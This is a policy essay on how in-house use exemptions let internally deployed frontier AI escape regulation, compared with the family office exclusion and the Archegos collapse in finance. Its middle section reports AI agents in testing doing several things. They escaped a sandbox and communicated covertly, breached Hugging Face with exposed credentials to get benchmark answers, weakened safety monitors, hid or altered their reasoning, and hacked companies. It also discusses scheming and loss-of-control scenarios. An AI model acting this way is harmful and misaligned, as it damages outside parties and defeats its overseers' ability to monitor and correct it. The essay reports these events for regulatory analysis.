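# In-house use exemptions in regulation and the supervision of internally deployed frontier AI

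## What internal deployment is and how a law can miss it

Many laws apply to a business when it sells something or offers it to others, but apply only partly or not at all when the business uses the same thing only for itself. A rule with that effect is an in-house exemption. Legislators have written such exemptions into laws on finance, telecommunications, digital identity and personal data, either as an explicit exception or through how they defined a term.

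The question now arises for artificial intelligence because of how labs use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Labs are the companies that develop these models. A lab uses a new model for its own coding and research before any customer sees it, and may never release it. If a law applies only when a model is sold or released, the lab can use the model internally for years without having to test it or report on it under that law. The older in-house exemptions had good reasons behind them, though, and it is not obvious which of those reasons apply to AI.

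### Internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use only within the organisation that developed it. (An AI system is a model plus the software, tools and permissions around it.) *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses almost the same definition and distinguishes internal deployment from development. An internally deployed system already does operational work that produces value for the company, whereas a tool still under construction does not.

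A lab has deployed a model internally once its staff rely on the model's answers for their work, such as fixing a bug or choosing the next experiment. This differs from training, a very long computation that adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and from testing, in which the lab gives the model tasks in order to learn about the model. Release, also called external deployment, gives customers or the public access.

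The definition does not specify a duration or purpose. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that exclusive access may last a few months or the model's whole life, and that legal or personnel staff may use the model just as researchers do. Who counts as inside is less settled. One definition that Pistillo collects, from the researchers Acharya and Delaney, still treats a model as internal when the company gives access to a few outside experts, while Meta's definition includes only Meta personnel. Giving one outside tester a login could therefore end a model's "internal" status under Meta's definition but not under Acharya and Delaney's.

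The boundary between training and internal deployment is harder to draw. Labs save versions of a model's weights during training, called checkpoints, and sometimes start using one internally before training ends. Anthropic's account of its model Claude Opus 4.6, which Pistillo cites, describes several late-training snapshots in provisional internal use, with uptake growing over time. Kwon and Casper also describe how a system can go from an experiment to something the company depends on without any moment that anyone would call deployment. Drafters have to address this problem because a legal duty must start at some moment.

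The internal version of a model can also differ from the released one. Labs usually train a released model to refuse harmful requests, but their researchers also work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with whatever the user asks. An internal system may also have permissions that no customer would get, such as permission to change the company's code or launch a training run. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred parts of this picture, because labs publish little about their internal arrangements. Their account of why labs would keep a model in-house is better supported. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour a lab has, so a model that can do some of their work may be worth more in internal use than on sale. Selling access also gives competitors a tool for catching up.

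### Person, thing and trigger

A statute's scope provision defines whom and what the statute covers. It identifies a regulated person, a regulated thing or activity, and a trigger, which is the event that starts the duty. The duty applies only when all three are present. For example, a food law might require *manufacturers* to label *packaged food* before they *offer it for sale*. A bakery that wraps sandwiches for its own night shift manufactures packaged food, but it doesn't offer those sandwiches for sale, so it doesn't have to label them.

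Much of the American debate about frontier AI concerns what should trigger a law. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, sort the possible triggers into properties of the model, properties of its use and properties of the company. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was based on the model and would have covered those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Texas's HB 1709 was based on use and would have covered systems that materially affect a consumer's access to services such as banking or health care. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour triggers based on the company, and their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on broadly capable AI research and development.

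These choices affect whether a law covers a model that is used only inside the company. Thresholds based on training operations or research budgets can cover such a model, because neither figure depends on whether outsiders get access. A rule about decisions that affect consumers will usually not cover a model whose only users are engineers. Even a law that covers the right company and the right model may impose its duties only upon release, which the lab can postpone indefinitely.

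In-house use can drop out of a law through a definition that requires a third party, through an express exemption, or through a threshold.

The definition is the easiest to overlook, because it can exclude internal use without the word "exempt". Verbs like *supply*, *provide* and *offer* normally involve two parties, so they don't normally cover a firm that uses its own system in-house. One example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. As Kwon and Casper read it, the bill obliges developers of advanced systems to hand over information on request, whether or not they deploy anything. But it prohibits only non-compliant deployment, and it defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the prohibition doesn't cover a system that stays in that custody. A law can also exclude internal use through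 its definition of the regulated system. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists deployment context among the elements a drafter might include in that term, alongside technical inputs and measured capabilities. If the definition required public availability, an unreleased model would not legally be a frontier model, however capable it was.

A definition can also bring internal deployment within a law's scope. The EU AI Act covers "putting into service", which it defines to include supply for the provider's own use. Where a text leaves the meaning of "deploy" open, coverage depends heavily on interpretation. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed texts in the United States and the European Union and concluded that "deploy" could in most cases mean more than public or commercial release. But a regulator can rely much less on an interpretation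 that a court might accept than on a sentence that names internal use.

An express exemption is easier to find. The law covers an activity and then exempts part of it, usually on conditions. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act (recitals explain the binding articles that follow them) states that the duties on general-purpose models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. Research exemptions are also of this kind. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, exempts scientific research from some of its duties if the work is done under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year.

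That tonne is a threshold, and thresholds often exempt in-house use without mentioning it. A law that counts customers, users or sales will tend to leave out a firm that has none. American investment law exempted family offices, which manage the money of a single wealthy family, first through a threshold and later by name. When the US securities regulator, the SEC, announced a new rule for them in 2011, it explained that they had historically avoided registration because advisers with fewer than 15 clients did not have to register. That threshold also exempted hedge fund advisers, and Congress abolished it to reach them. It then told the SEC to define family offices and exempt them by name. Family offices that met the new definition remained exempt, but now because of a deliberate decision about them rather than the number of clients they had.

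Thresholds based on training compute, by contrast, can cover a lab with no customers, but compute tracks capability only loosely. Critics of SB 1047 expected the price of 10^26 operations to fall until ordinary developers crossed that threshold, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. A compute threshold can also miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding.

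### Why lawmakers leave in-house use alone

Legislators usually have reasonable grounds for exempting a firm's use of its own tools, so it would be a mistake to attribute these exemptions to carelessness.

When a company uses its own product in-house, there is no customer to protect. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis (EPA 2010) list the market failures that federal agencies look for before they regulate: market power, inadequate or unequal information, and externalities (costs that fall on outsiders). A firm cannot overcharge itself, or hide a defect from itself the way a seller can from a buyer. Licensing, disclosure and fair-dealing rules therefore lose most of their purpose when buyer and seller are the same company.

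The firm also knows the product and bears the loss if it fails. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that decide whether a society does better with lawsuits after an accident or safety rules before it: the relative knowledge of the authority and the private party, the party's ability to pay for the harm in full, the chance that it would escape suit, and administrative cost. A firm that is both injurer and victim understands its own tool better than an inspector would and bears the whole loss itself, so nobody needs to sue. Supervision would spend public money to correct a mistake that the firm already has every reason to avoid.

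Limited public money is another argument for exempting in-house use. The executive order on regulation that EPA quotes tells agencies to issue only rules that a statute requires, that are needed to interpret a statute, or that answer a "compelling need". Officials who understand frontier AI are even scarcer than money. Ball and Ramakrishnan defend a high spending threshold partly because it spares start-ups and directs the few competent regulators to the companies that matter most. By the same logic, reviewing a firm's private scheduling software would take regulators' time away from a product that millions of people use.

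Protecting trade secrets and research is another argument for lighter rules on internal use. Kwon and Casper, who want more oversight of internal systems, accept that labs have a legitimate interest in keeping their models and methods confidential, that forced disclosure could leak to competitors, and that a badly drawn line could discourage useful experiments. Pistillo suggests that research may face lighter rules because properly controlled conditions would contain the effects of an accident. The case for exempting research is stronger in AI because some safety researchers deliberately train small models, known as model organisms, to have dangerous traits so that they can study those traits. A rule that required proof of safety before any internal use would affect these researchers early and severely.

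Nearly all of this reasoning assumes that harm stays inside the firm. When a firm deals only with itself, two of the market failures on the EPA's list, unequal information and market power, disappear, but externalities are unchanged. Shavell's factors also no longer all favor leaving the firm alone when the victim is a stranger. The firm probably still knows more than the authority does, which remains a real argument against intervening. But the damages from a large enough accident exceed what any company can pay, and people who have never heard of an internal system are badly placed to sue over it. The trade-secret argument holds up best, though it supports confidential reporting at least as well as no reporting.

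The assumption that risk comes from external use is sound for many in-house tools. A company's private spreadsheet rarely harms outsiders, but a steam boiler can injure a mill's neighbours whether the mill bought it or built it for its own use. Kwon and Casper argue that AI laws took the assumption from product regulation without anyone checking that it fits. An example in Ball and Ramakrishnan suggests how it might fail. A developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets has released nothing and has no customers, but everyone it trades with is an outsider. Recital 97 at least makes the assumption explicit and withdraws the exemption when internal use affects people's rights, while a definition of "deploy" alone contains no such check.

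### An example lab

Suppose a lab trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold in SB 1047. The lab never sells access to the model. Its staff and a large number of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, use the model on the lab's own computers to write code and run experiments for a successor.

A law that applies only when a model is supplied to a third party does not cover this lab. Neither does a threshold based on the number of clients, since the lab has none. A threshold of 10^26 training operations covers the model, although the lab may still have no duties until it releases something. Whether an express exemption for internal processes applies would depend on its conditions, particularly on whether a model that builds other models affects anyone outside the lab. It is unclear whether a research exemption would apply, because the work is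 research in the ordinary sense but is also how the lab makes its next product.

Suppose the agents discover a more efficient design, and the lab uses it to train a successor with 8 × 10^25 operations. The successor could be more capable than its predecessor and still fall below the compute threshold that the predecessor crossed. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the law should cover such a model because a covered model helped to design it, and what should happen if human researchers contributed a large share of the idea. A drafter who relies on a compute threshold has to answer both questions in advance.

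## What unreleased models do inside the labs, and a case that reached outside

The lab in that example resembles real ones. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed a model it had built but did not plan to release, and both published figures on how much of their research and coding is now done by AI agents. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into another company's systems.

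### How far ahead internal models run

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, put the average lead of internal models over public ones at about two months in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. A lead in months is easiest to measure when the lab eventually releases the model, because one can count from first internal use to release. If the lab never releases it, the best substitute for the release date is the date on which some public model first matches its test scores. A figure in months also does not show how much more the internal model can do, which matters a good deal when models improve quickly.

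Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an unreleased system, "Model 2", that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, a model customers could already use, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2.

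OpenAI's counterpart is the research prototype behind the July breach. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the prototype as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had just released. OpenAI later described the two as comparable in scale in a technical report. It had trained the prototype for persistence and collaboration among agents, among other things. If the two models are similar in size, a threshold based on training compute might not distinguish them, even though the prototype was much more involved in the breach than GPT-5.6 Sol was.

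*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, describes unreleased models at both companies as "far more powerful" than the public ones. The sources give no measurement, but one public result points the same way. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

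Outsiders can check little of this. When METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research before that model's release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests during ten business days of access. This is limited evidence, but outsiders learn even less about a model with no release date, unless the lab arranges an assessment for some other reason.

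### What the labs use them for

The labs' own research is one of the main uses. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, people worked more hours than agents. At first, the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. Since January they have also done more technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning is still a tiny share of their output. One OpenAI team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments.

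OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report in November, which estimated how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved watching training runs for problems but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

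These rates do not isolate an improvement in the models because, as OpenAI cautions, researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. A survey is perhaps more telling. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would hypothetically sacrifice to keep the agents, and the median answer was 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff. In October, the median researcher used agent work worth $2,400 a day at list prices. Given these figures, Section 1's suggestion that a model may be worth more inside a lab than on sale looks more plausible. The figures also help explain why one proposal would have labs release a model before using it for research.

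Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merges into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

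It is harder to establish how much faster the research itself goes. In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, and the company conceded that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. Brinsa adds that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

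METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on access that the public did not have. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help competitors. As a result, the public has a conclusion about internal use but cannot see most of the evidence for it or follow most of the reasoning behind it.

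### Safeguards, permissions and access

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters at a briefing in late September that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*, Fortune). He suggested that switched-off cyber safeguards and too little adversarial testing might have contributed to recent incidents, but did not tie this to a specific case. He also doubted that the evaluations that labs publish before a release reflect the settings in which they had been using the model.

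Labs often have a good reason to switch safeguards off. To find out the most a model can do in a cyberattack, a lab has to remove the filters that would make it refuse. But safeguards can stay off for much longer than a short test. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off. Because labs use contractors, "internal" use can include many people who are not employees.

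The wider permissions of internal agents can extend to the safety systems themselves. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. This may be more relevant to internal deployment than any escape from a test, because labs now give agents coding work.

Many of the employees who spoke to Mills in November no longer believe that their companies can safely release their strongest models, which proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of these models reportedly hide their reasoning or produce a misleading version of it for human monitors. The sources disagree about whether researchers can fix this. Outsiders cannot verify these anonymous accounts, but Anthropic's spokesperson did tell Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."

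According to Mills, both companies are discussing the option of no longer releasing future frontier models and using them only internally. A lab may see this as the cautious choice. But under a law whose duties start at release, withholding the most dangerous models because of the danger they pose would also remove them from supervision.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in a sandbox meant to isolate them from the internet, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service. OpenAI had turned off the usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

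Most of what is known comes from OpenAI's technical report, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings in it. The trouble began in May, two months before the breach, when agents in training runs could not reach files that their tasks required and began leaving messages for one another on the package service. By 26 May some had used the service to get onto the internet, and an internal team noticed around then.

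On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day and responders traced the activity to the test, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI took the service offline only after it failed on 4 July. The company added protections and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered.

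Agents reached the internet again on 8 July. They were trying to solve the benchmark and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. Between 10 and 13 July they combined login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They copied four private code repositories, obtained some internal data and took administrator-level control of a cluster of production servers. They went from a single foothold to control across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

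Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It told law enforcement before OpenAI made the connection, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible, as the software developer Simon Willison notes in his chronology. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

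OpenAI's own alert, on 19 July, was about agents that had taken over parts of its research infrastructure. This activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Responders investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July the two companies compared their findings and discovered that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI disclosed the events publicly on 21 July.

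On 28 July OpenAI clarified that the "pre-release model" in its first statement was an internal prototype it had never intended to release, and disclosed that agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face published its own 23-page report at about the same time, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published its technical report, which included the missed warnings of May and June, in August. According to the report, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July, and four days later found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family.

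The main victim was Hugging Face, whose private code, credentials and staff time were affected. Agents also downloaded a private file from a user's account and used an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal as a relay. OpenAI's own customers lost no data.

This case weakens several of the arguments for exempting in-house tools. On Shavell's factor of knowledge, OpenAI should have been well placed to notice the attack, since it had built the models and had the logs and alerts, yet the victim noticed first. Parties other than OpenAI bore most of the loss. It is unclear whether Hugging Face could have worked out whom to hold responsible without OpenAI's help, although its records did include the name of an OpenAI server.

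The breach is an imperfect example of internal deployment because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, although a few OpenAI staff did use the prototype for research. A law that covered only models used for work inside the company could therefore have missed the breach, and one triggered by release would have missed the prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol raises a further problem because it had been released, but the agents ran on a configuration with reduced safeguards that the public could not use. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe.

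Congress reacted quickly, and with a gap of just this kind. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced on 23 July, names the breach as an example of the danger. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the bill's reporting duty covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach happened during structured testing, so OpenAI would apparently not have had to report it under this bill, however much damage it had caused. (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have incident-reporting duties of their own.)

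Other incidents suggest that the breach was not isolated. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies during testing, again without the monitoring it uses on public versions. Gioino reports that in September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging at least 80 escapes from test environments.

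OpenAI tightened its controls after the breach. In August it placed extra security restrictions on Astra, its next model, because early evidence suggested critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, OpenAI's computing power for Astra-class training fell by 59%, but OpenAI found that about 85% of that reduction had shifted to work on other models. This matters for regulation because restricting one internal model may slow that model's development but barely slow the lab's overall research.

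### Loss of control and unseen power

Stix and colleagues wrote before any of these events and focused on two scenarios, a lab losing control of a system and a lab gaining a great deal of power without anyone outside noticing.

Loss of control starts with scheming, their term for when a system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Suppose a lab puts such a system to work on AI research without realising that it is scheming. The work gives the system access to code, computing power and the training of later models, and that access grows as the lab hands over more tasks. In the worst case, the system takes over the work of the safety researchers who might have caught it.

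There is now evidence for parts of this scenario. Labs hand much of their research work to agents. Agents at OpenAI escaped their containment, shared what they found across separate test runs and went undetected for days, while others weakened the monitoring. Sam Manning, Chan's colleague at GovAI, said agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to hide what they had done and alter the transcripts of their reasoning. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

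The concern about scheming still rests mostly on argument. OpenAI found that everything the agents did at Hugging Face was aimed narrowly at solving the benchmark. This is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Reward hacking can do serious damage without a hidden long-term goal, and none of these incidents shows a model shaping its successors to serve one. A milder form of the problem may already exist, however, because bad habits might pass from a flawed training environment into a model without any scheming. The prototype's agents, which set up a new message system in July, had trained during the weeks when earlier agents were using the old one.

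The power scenario could occur even if the models are aligned. If AI speeds up AI research, each model could help build a better one, a feedback loop that Stix and colleagues call an "intelligence explosion". A lab that kept the results to itself could accumulate power that no one outside could see or restrain. They suggest this might disrupt democratic institutions, either gradually or suddenly.

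There is decent evidence for the speed-up and for the secrecy around it, but the explosion is a forecast. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the bottleneck as the rest get faster, and computing power is also a limit. An average lead of two months would also leave a lab little time to turn an advantage into dominance, unless research accelerates sharply or labs stop releasing their best models. People inside the labs still take the possibility seriously. More than 1,200 employees signed a statement in July asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since called for mandatory safety rules.

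Hugging Face could see that something had gone wrong on its servers. But if a lab were quietly pulling far ahead, there might be no breach and no victim to report it, so a duty to report incidents would not reveal the lab's lead. A regulator would need regular information about what the lab's internal models can do and how the lab uses them.

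## Finance: family offices, intragroup swaps and closed payment networks

Financial regulators have already dealt with a large firm that had no outside clients and reported very little. Archegos Capital Management managed the fortune of one investor, Bill Hwang, and US law did not treat it as an investment adviser because it did not manage money for the public. When it collapsed in March 2021, its banks lost more than $10 billion. EU rules on derivatives and payments also exempt some in-house activity, but they often require the firm to notify a supervisor, who can object.

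### The family office rule

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 regulates people who give investment advice for a living. According to *Family Offices and the Investment Advisers Act*, a guide by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, to count as an adviser a person or firm must receive compensation, be in the business of advising, and advise others about securities such as shares or bonds. Someone who invests their own savings doesn't meet the third test because they advise nobody else, but a family office can meet all three because its professional staff advise many relatives and trusts.

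The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, replaced the client threshold with the exclusion described in Section 1, which covers family offices by name. Until then, an office with too many clients for the threshold could ask the SEC for an individual order exempting it. An order cost about $200,000 in legal fees, and 13 offices had obtained one.

The SEC set three conditions for family offices in its final rule, published in the Federal Register (2011). The office may advise only "family clients". Family clients must own all of the office, and family members or their entities must control it. It may not present itself to the public as an investment adviser.

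Much of the rule concerns who counts as family. The family chooses a common ancestor, living or dead, and that person's descendants qualify for up to ten generations, along with their current and former spouses. The SEC set a limit because it feared that a commercial adviser could otherwise choose an extremely remote ancestor and treat its customers as relatives. Executives and experienced investment staff may also invest through the office, because the SEC thought they knew enough to protect themselves. The SEC refused to cover offices that serve several families, and unrelated families can't get around this by each setting up an office and staffing all of the offices with the same people.

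The SEC's reason for the exclusion was that a family office is "essentially a family managing its own wealth". Relatives who fall out can settle the dispute among themselves or go to a state court. Kramon (2026), in *Here's Why Single-Family Offices for the Ultrawealthy Don't Have to Register*, quotes a Dallas lawyer, Burke McDavid, making the same point: "They don't need to be protected from themselves." This is a good argument if the purpose of the Advisers Act is to protect clients.

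However, all three conditions concern the office's relationship with its clients. None concerns the people it trades with, and the rule doesn't limit the office's size or borrowing. An office decides for itself whether it qualifies and doesn't have to tell the SEC. In 2011 the SEC could only cite outside estimates of the number of US family offices, which ranged from under 1,000 to 5,000. The exclusion is also unusually complete, because a qualifying family office is not an adviser under the Act and so no part of the Act applies to it. An adviser that is merely exempt from registration must still obey the Act's anti-fraud provisions.

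### How Archegos built its positions

Archegos began as Tiger Asia, a hedge fund that managed money for outside investors. In 2012 Tiger Asia settled insider-trading allegations with the SEC and pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Hwang returned the investors' money, renamed the firm and continued as a family office with about $500 million, which the family office rule allowed despite his record.

Archegos made most of its bets through total return swaps. In a total return swap on a company's shares, a bank agrees to pay its client any increase in the shares' value, and the client agrees to pay the bank any decrease. The client never owns the shares. The bank usually buys them, so its gain or loss on the shares cancels what it owes or receives under the swap. The client deposits a fraction of the shares' value, called initial margin, as security.

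This arrangement gives the client leverage, meaning a position larger than its own money could buy. In an example from ESMA's *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), an analysis by the EU's securities regulator, a client with €100 million and a margin rate of 20% obtains exposure to €500 million of shares. If the shares rise by 10%, the client gains €50 million, half its original capital, and if they fall by 20%, it loses all €100 million.

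According to Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a committee of the bank's directors commissioned from a law firm, Archegos persuaded the bank, one of its main ones, to cut the standard margin on its swaps in 2019 from an average of about 20% to 7.5%. At that rate, €100 million of margin supports more than €1.3 billion of exposure, and a 7.5% fall in the value of the position uses up the margin.

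Credit Suisse also set the dollar amount of each margin when the swap began and kept it fixed. If Archegos deposited $7.5 million for a swap on $100 million of shares and the shares then doubled in value, the margin would still be $7.5 million, which is less than 4% of the new position. By September 2020, the average margin on Archegos's swaps at the bank had fallen to 5.9%.

Archegos also received cash when its positions gained value. Credit Suisse had to pay it nearly $1.13 billion between October and December 2020. When Archegos entered into more swaps, its banks bought more shares to hedge them, and this tended to raise prices further. ESMA found that Archegos quadrupled its exposure to one company between late January and mid-March 2021, while the share price rose by 80%. The SEC later alleged that Hwang made some trades purely to raise prices. According to the SEC, Archegos grew from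 $1.5 billion with $10 billion of exposure in March 2020 to more than $36 billion with $160 billion of exposure a year later.

Archegos spread its trades over at least eight counterparties, each of which saw only a fraction of the total, according to a complaint by the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator. The complaint alleges that when the banks asked, Archegos gave them false information about its largest positions, its total exposure and its available cash.

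### The collapse in March 2021

On Monday 22 March, shares in the media company ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest position, fell by 6.7%. On Tuesday Archegos still had more than $600 million of excess margin at Credit Suisse. By Wednesday it had none left and had to pay the bank a further $175 million. Shares in Tencent Music, another large position, fell by 20% the same day.

Credit Suisse calculated that it would need another $2.7 billion from Archegos on Thursday. It called Archegos on Wednesday evening to warn it, and Archegos replied that it could not pay because other banks' demands had used up its cash. The chief executive of Credit Suisse's investment bank recalled first hearing of Archegos that evening.

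On Thursday evening Archegos told its banks together that it had $120 billion of gross exposure and $9–10 billion of its own money left. On these figures, a further loss of about 8% on its positions would have wiped it out. It asked the banks to hold off while it sold gradually, and they declined. Holding off together might have limited the fall in prices, but any bank that sold first would get a better price than the others.

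On Friday 26 March Credit Suisse declared Archegos in default and began to sell shares. Banks that had bought shares to hedge their swaps with Archegos would now bear the loss themselves if prices fell further. Two of the stocks fell by more than 27% that day.

When Archegos, Bill Hwang's family office, collapsed, Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion, Nomura $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley and UBS about $0.9 billion each, and Mitsubishi UFJ $0.3 billion. ESMA concluded that the collapse did not threaten financial stability, because markets were otherwise calm and the banks had enough capital. But the margin calls also hurt other shareholders, wiping out more than $100 billion of market value within days, according to Hwang's indictment, which Fortune (2024) reported.

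### Which duties would have helped

The most relevant duty Archegos escaped was filing Form PF, a confidential report in which hedge fund advisers describe their funds' operations and strategies to the SEC and the council of US regulators that monitors financial stability. Form PF might have revealed a large, highly leveraged and concentrated portfolio. However, large hedge fund advisers filed it quarterly, up to 60 days after the quarter ended, so a report on the end of 2020 would have reached regulators around 1 March 2021. By 26 February, according to ESMA, Archegos's net exposure to banks in the EU was already seven times its level at the end of December. The form could have given an early warning but would have missed the steepest part of the build-up.

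The other duties of a registered adviser would have made less difference. Advisers must disclose conflicts of interest and their disciplinary history to clients, but Archegos managed Hwang's own money, and he already knew his history. Registration also wouldn't have capped Archegos's borrowing.

Some of the most important gaps also applied to other investors. US rules require investors, including family offices, to disclose when they acquire more than 5% of a company's shares, but swaps did not count towards the 5%. Prosecutors said Hwang secretly controlled more than half of ViacomCBS's shares. A hedge fund could have hidden the same position in the same way. US rules on reporting individual swaps of this kind took effect only in November 2021, almost eight months after the collapse.

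The EU had for years required banks to report derivatives trades, whoever the client was. ESMA used these reports to reconstruct Archegos's growth and found that five stocks accounted for 80% of the bets on rising prices that Archegos had placed with EU banks. The banks filed the reports, so Archegos could not have falsified them in a filing of its own. But ESMA published its analysis more than a year after the collapse, and British banks, which handled most of the reported trades, had stopped reporting to the EU at the end of 2020. The reports would have helped only if someone had been looking for one client with very large positions at several banks.

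Credit Suisse's conduct also suggests that information is not enough. In August 2020 the bank estimated that it could lose just under $530 million if Archegos defaulted, against a limit of $20 million. It then switched Archegos to a milder stress test, but Archegos exceeded that test's limit too. In February 2021 the bank's engineers calculated that Archegos would have to post another $3 billion in margin if the bank applied the rules for Archegos's ordinary share account to its swaps. In March a senior committee decided to ask for $250 million if talks on a new margin system made no progress. Between 11 and 19 March the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion. According to the report, the bank's staff were afraid of losing the client.

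Fraud law applied to Archegos, although the Advisers Act did not. A court sentenced Hwang to 18 years in prison in 2024, and he has since applied for a presidential pardon, according to Reuters' *Archegos’ Bill Hwang requests pardon for massive fraud* (2026). The prosecution came too late to prevent the losses.

### What happened to the reforms

The most direct response was the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 4620* (2021), which Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in July 2021. It would have limited the exclusion to family offices with less than $750 million in assets, a threshold Archegos passed well before its final year. The bill would also have denied the exclusion to people subject to certain disciplinary orders and required smaller offices to keep records and report to the SEC. Another clause appears to have been meant for small offices with heavy borrowing, though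 its wording is muddled.

A House committee approved the bill a week later by 27 votes to 22. Only Democrats supported it, according to InvestmentNews' *House committee approves bill to increase family office oversight* (2021). ProPublica's record shows no later action, and the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2023. The 2011 rule remains in force without a cap.

In December 2021, the SEC tried to address the swaps themselves by proposing Rule 10B-1, which would have required anyone with a very large position in security-based swaps to disclose it promptly. A rule of this kind would have covered Archegos whatever its legal status. The SEC asked for further comments in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in June 2025 in its *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025). In 2023, it did adopt a companion rule, Rule 9j-1, against fraud and manipulation in these swaps.

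The SEC also adopted a rule in 2023 that makes large hedge fund advisers report extraordinary losses and major margin problems on Form PF within 72 hours. Family offices don't file Form PF, so a family office like Archegos would not have to make these reports.

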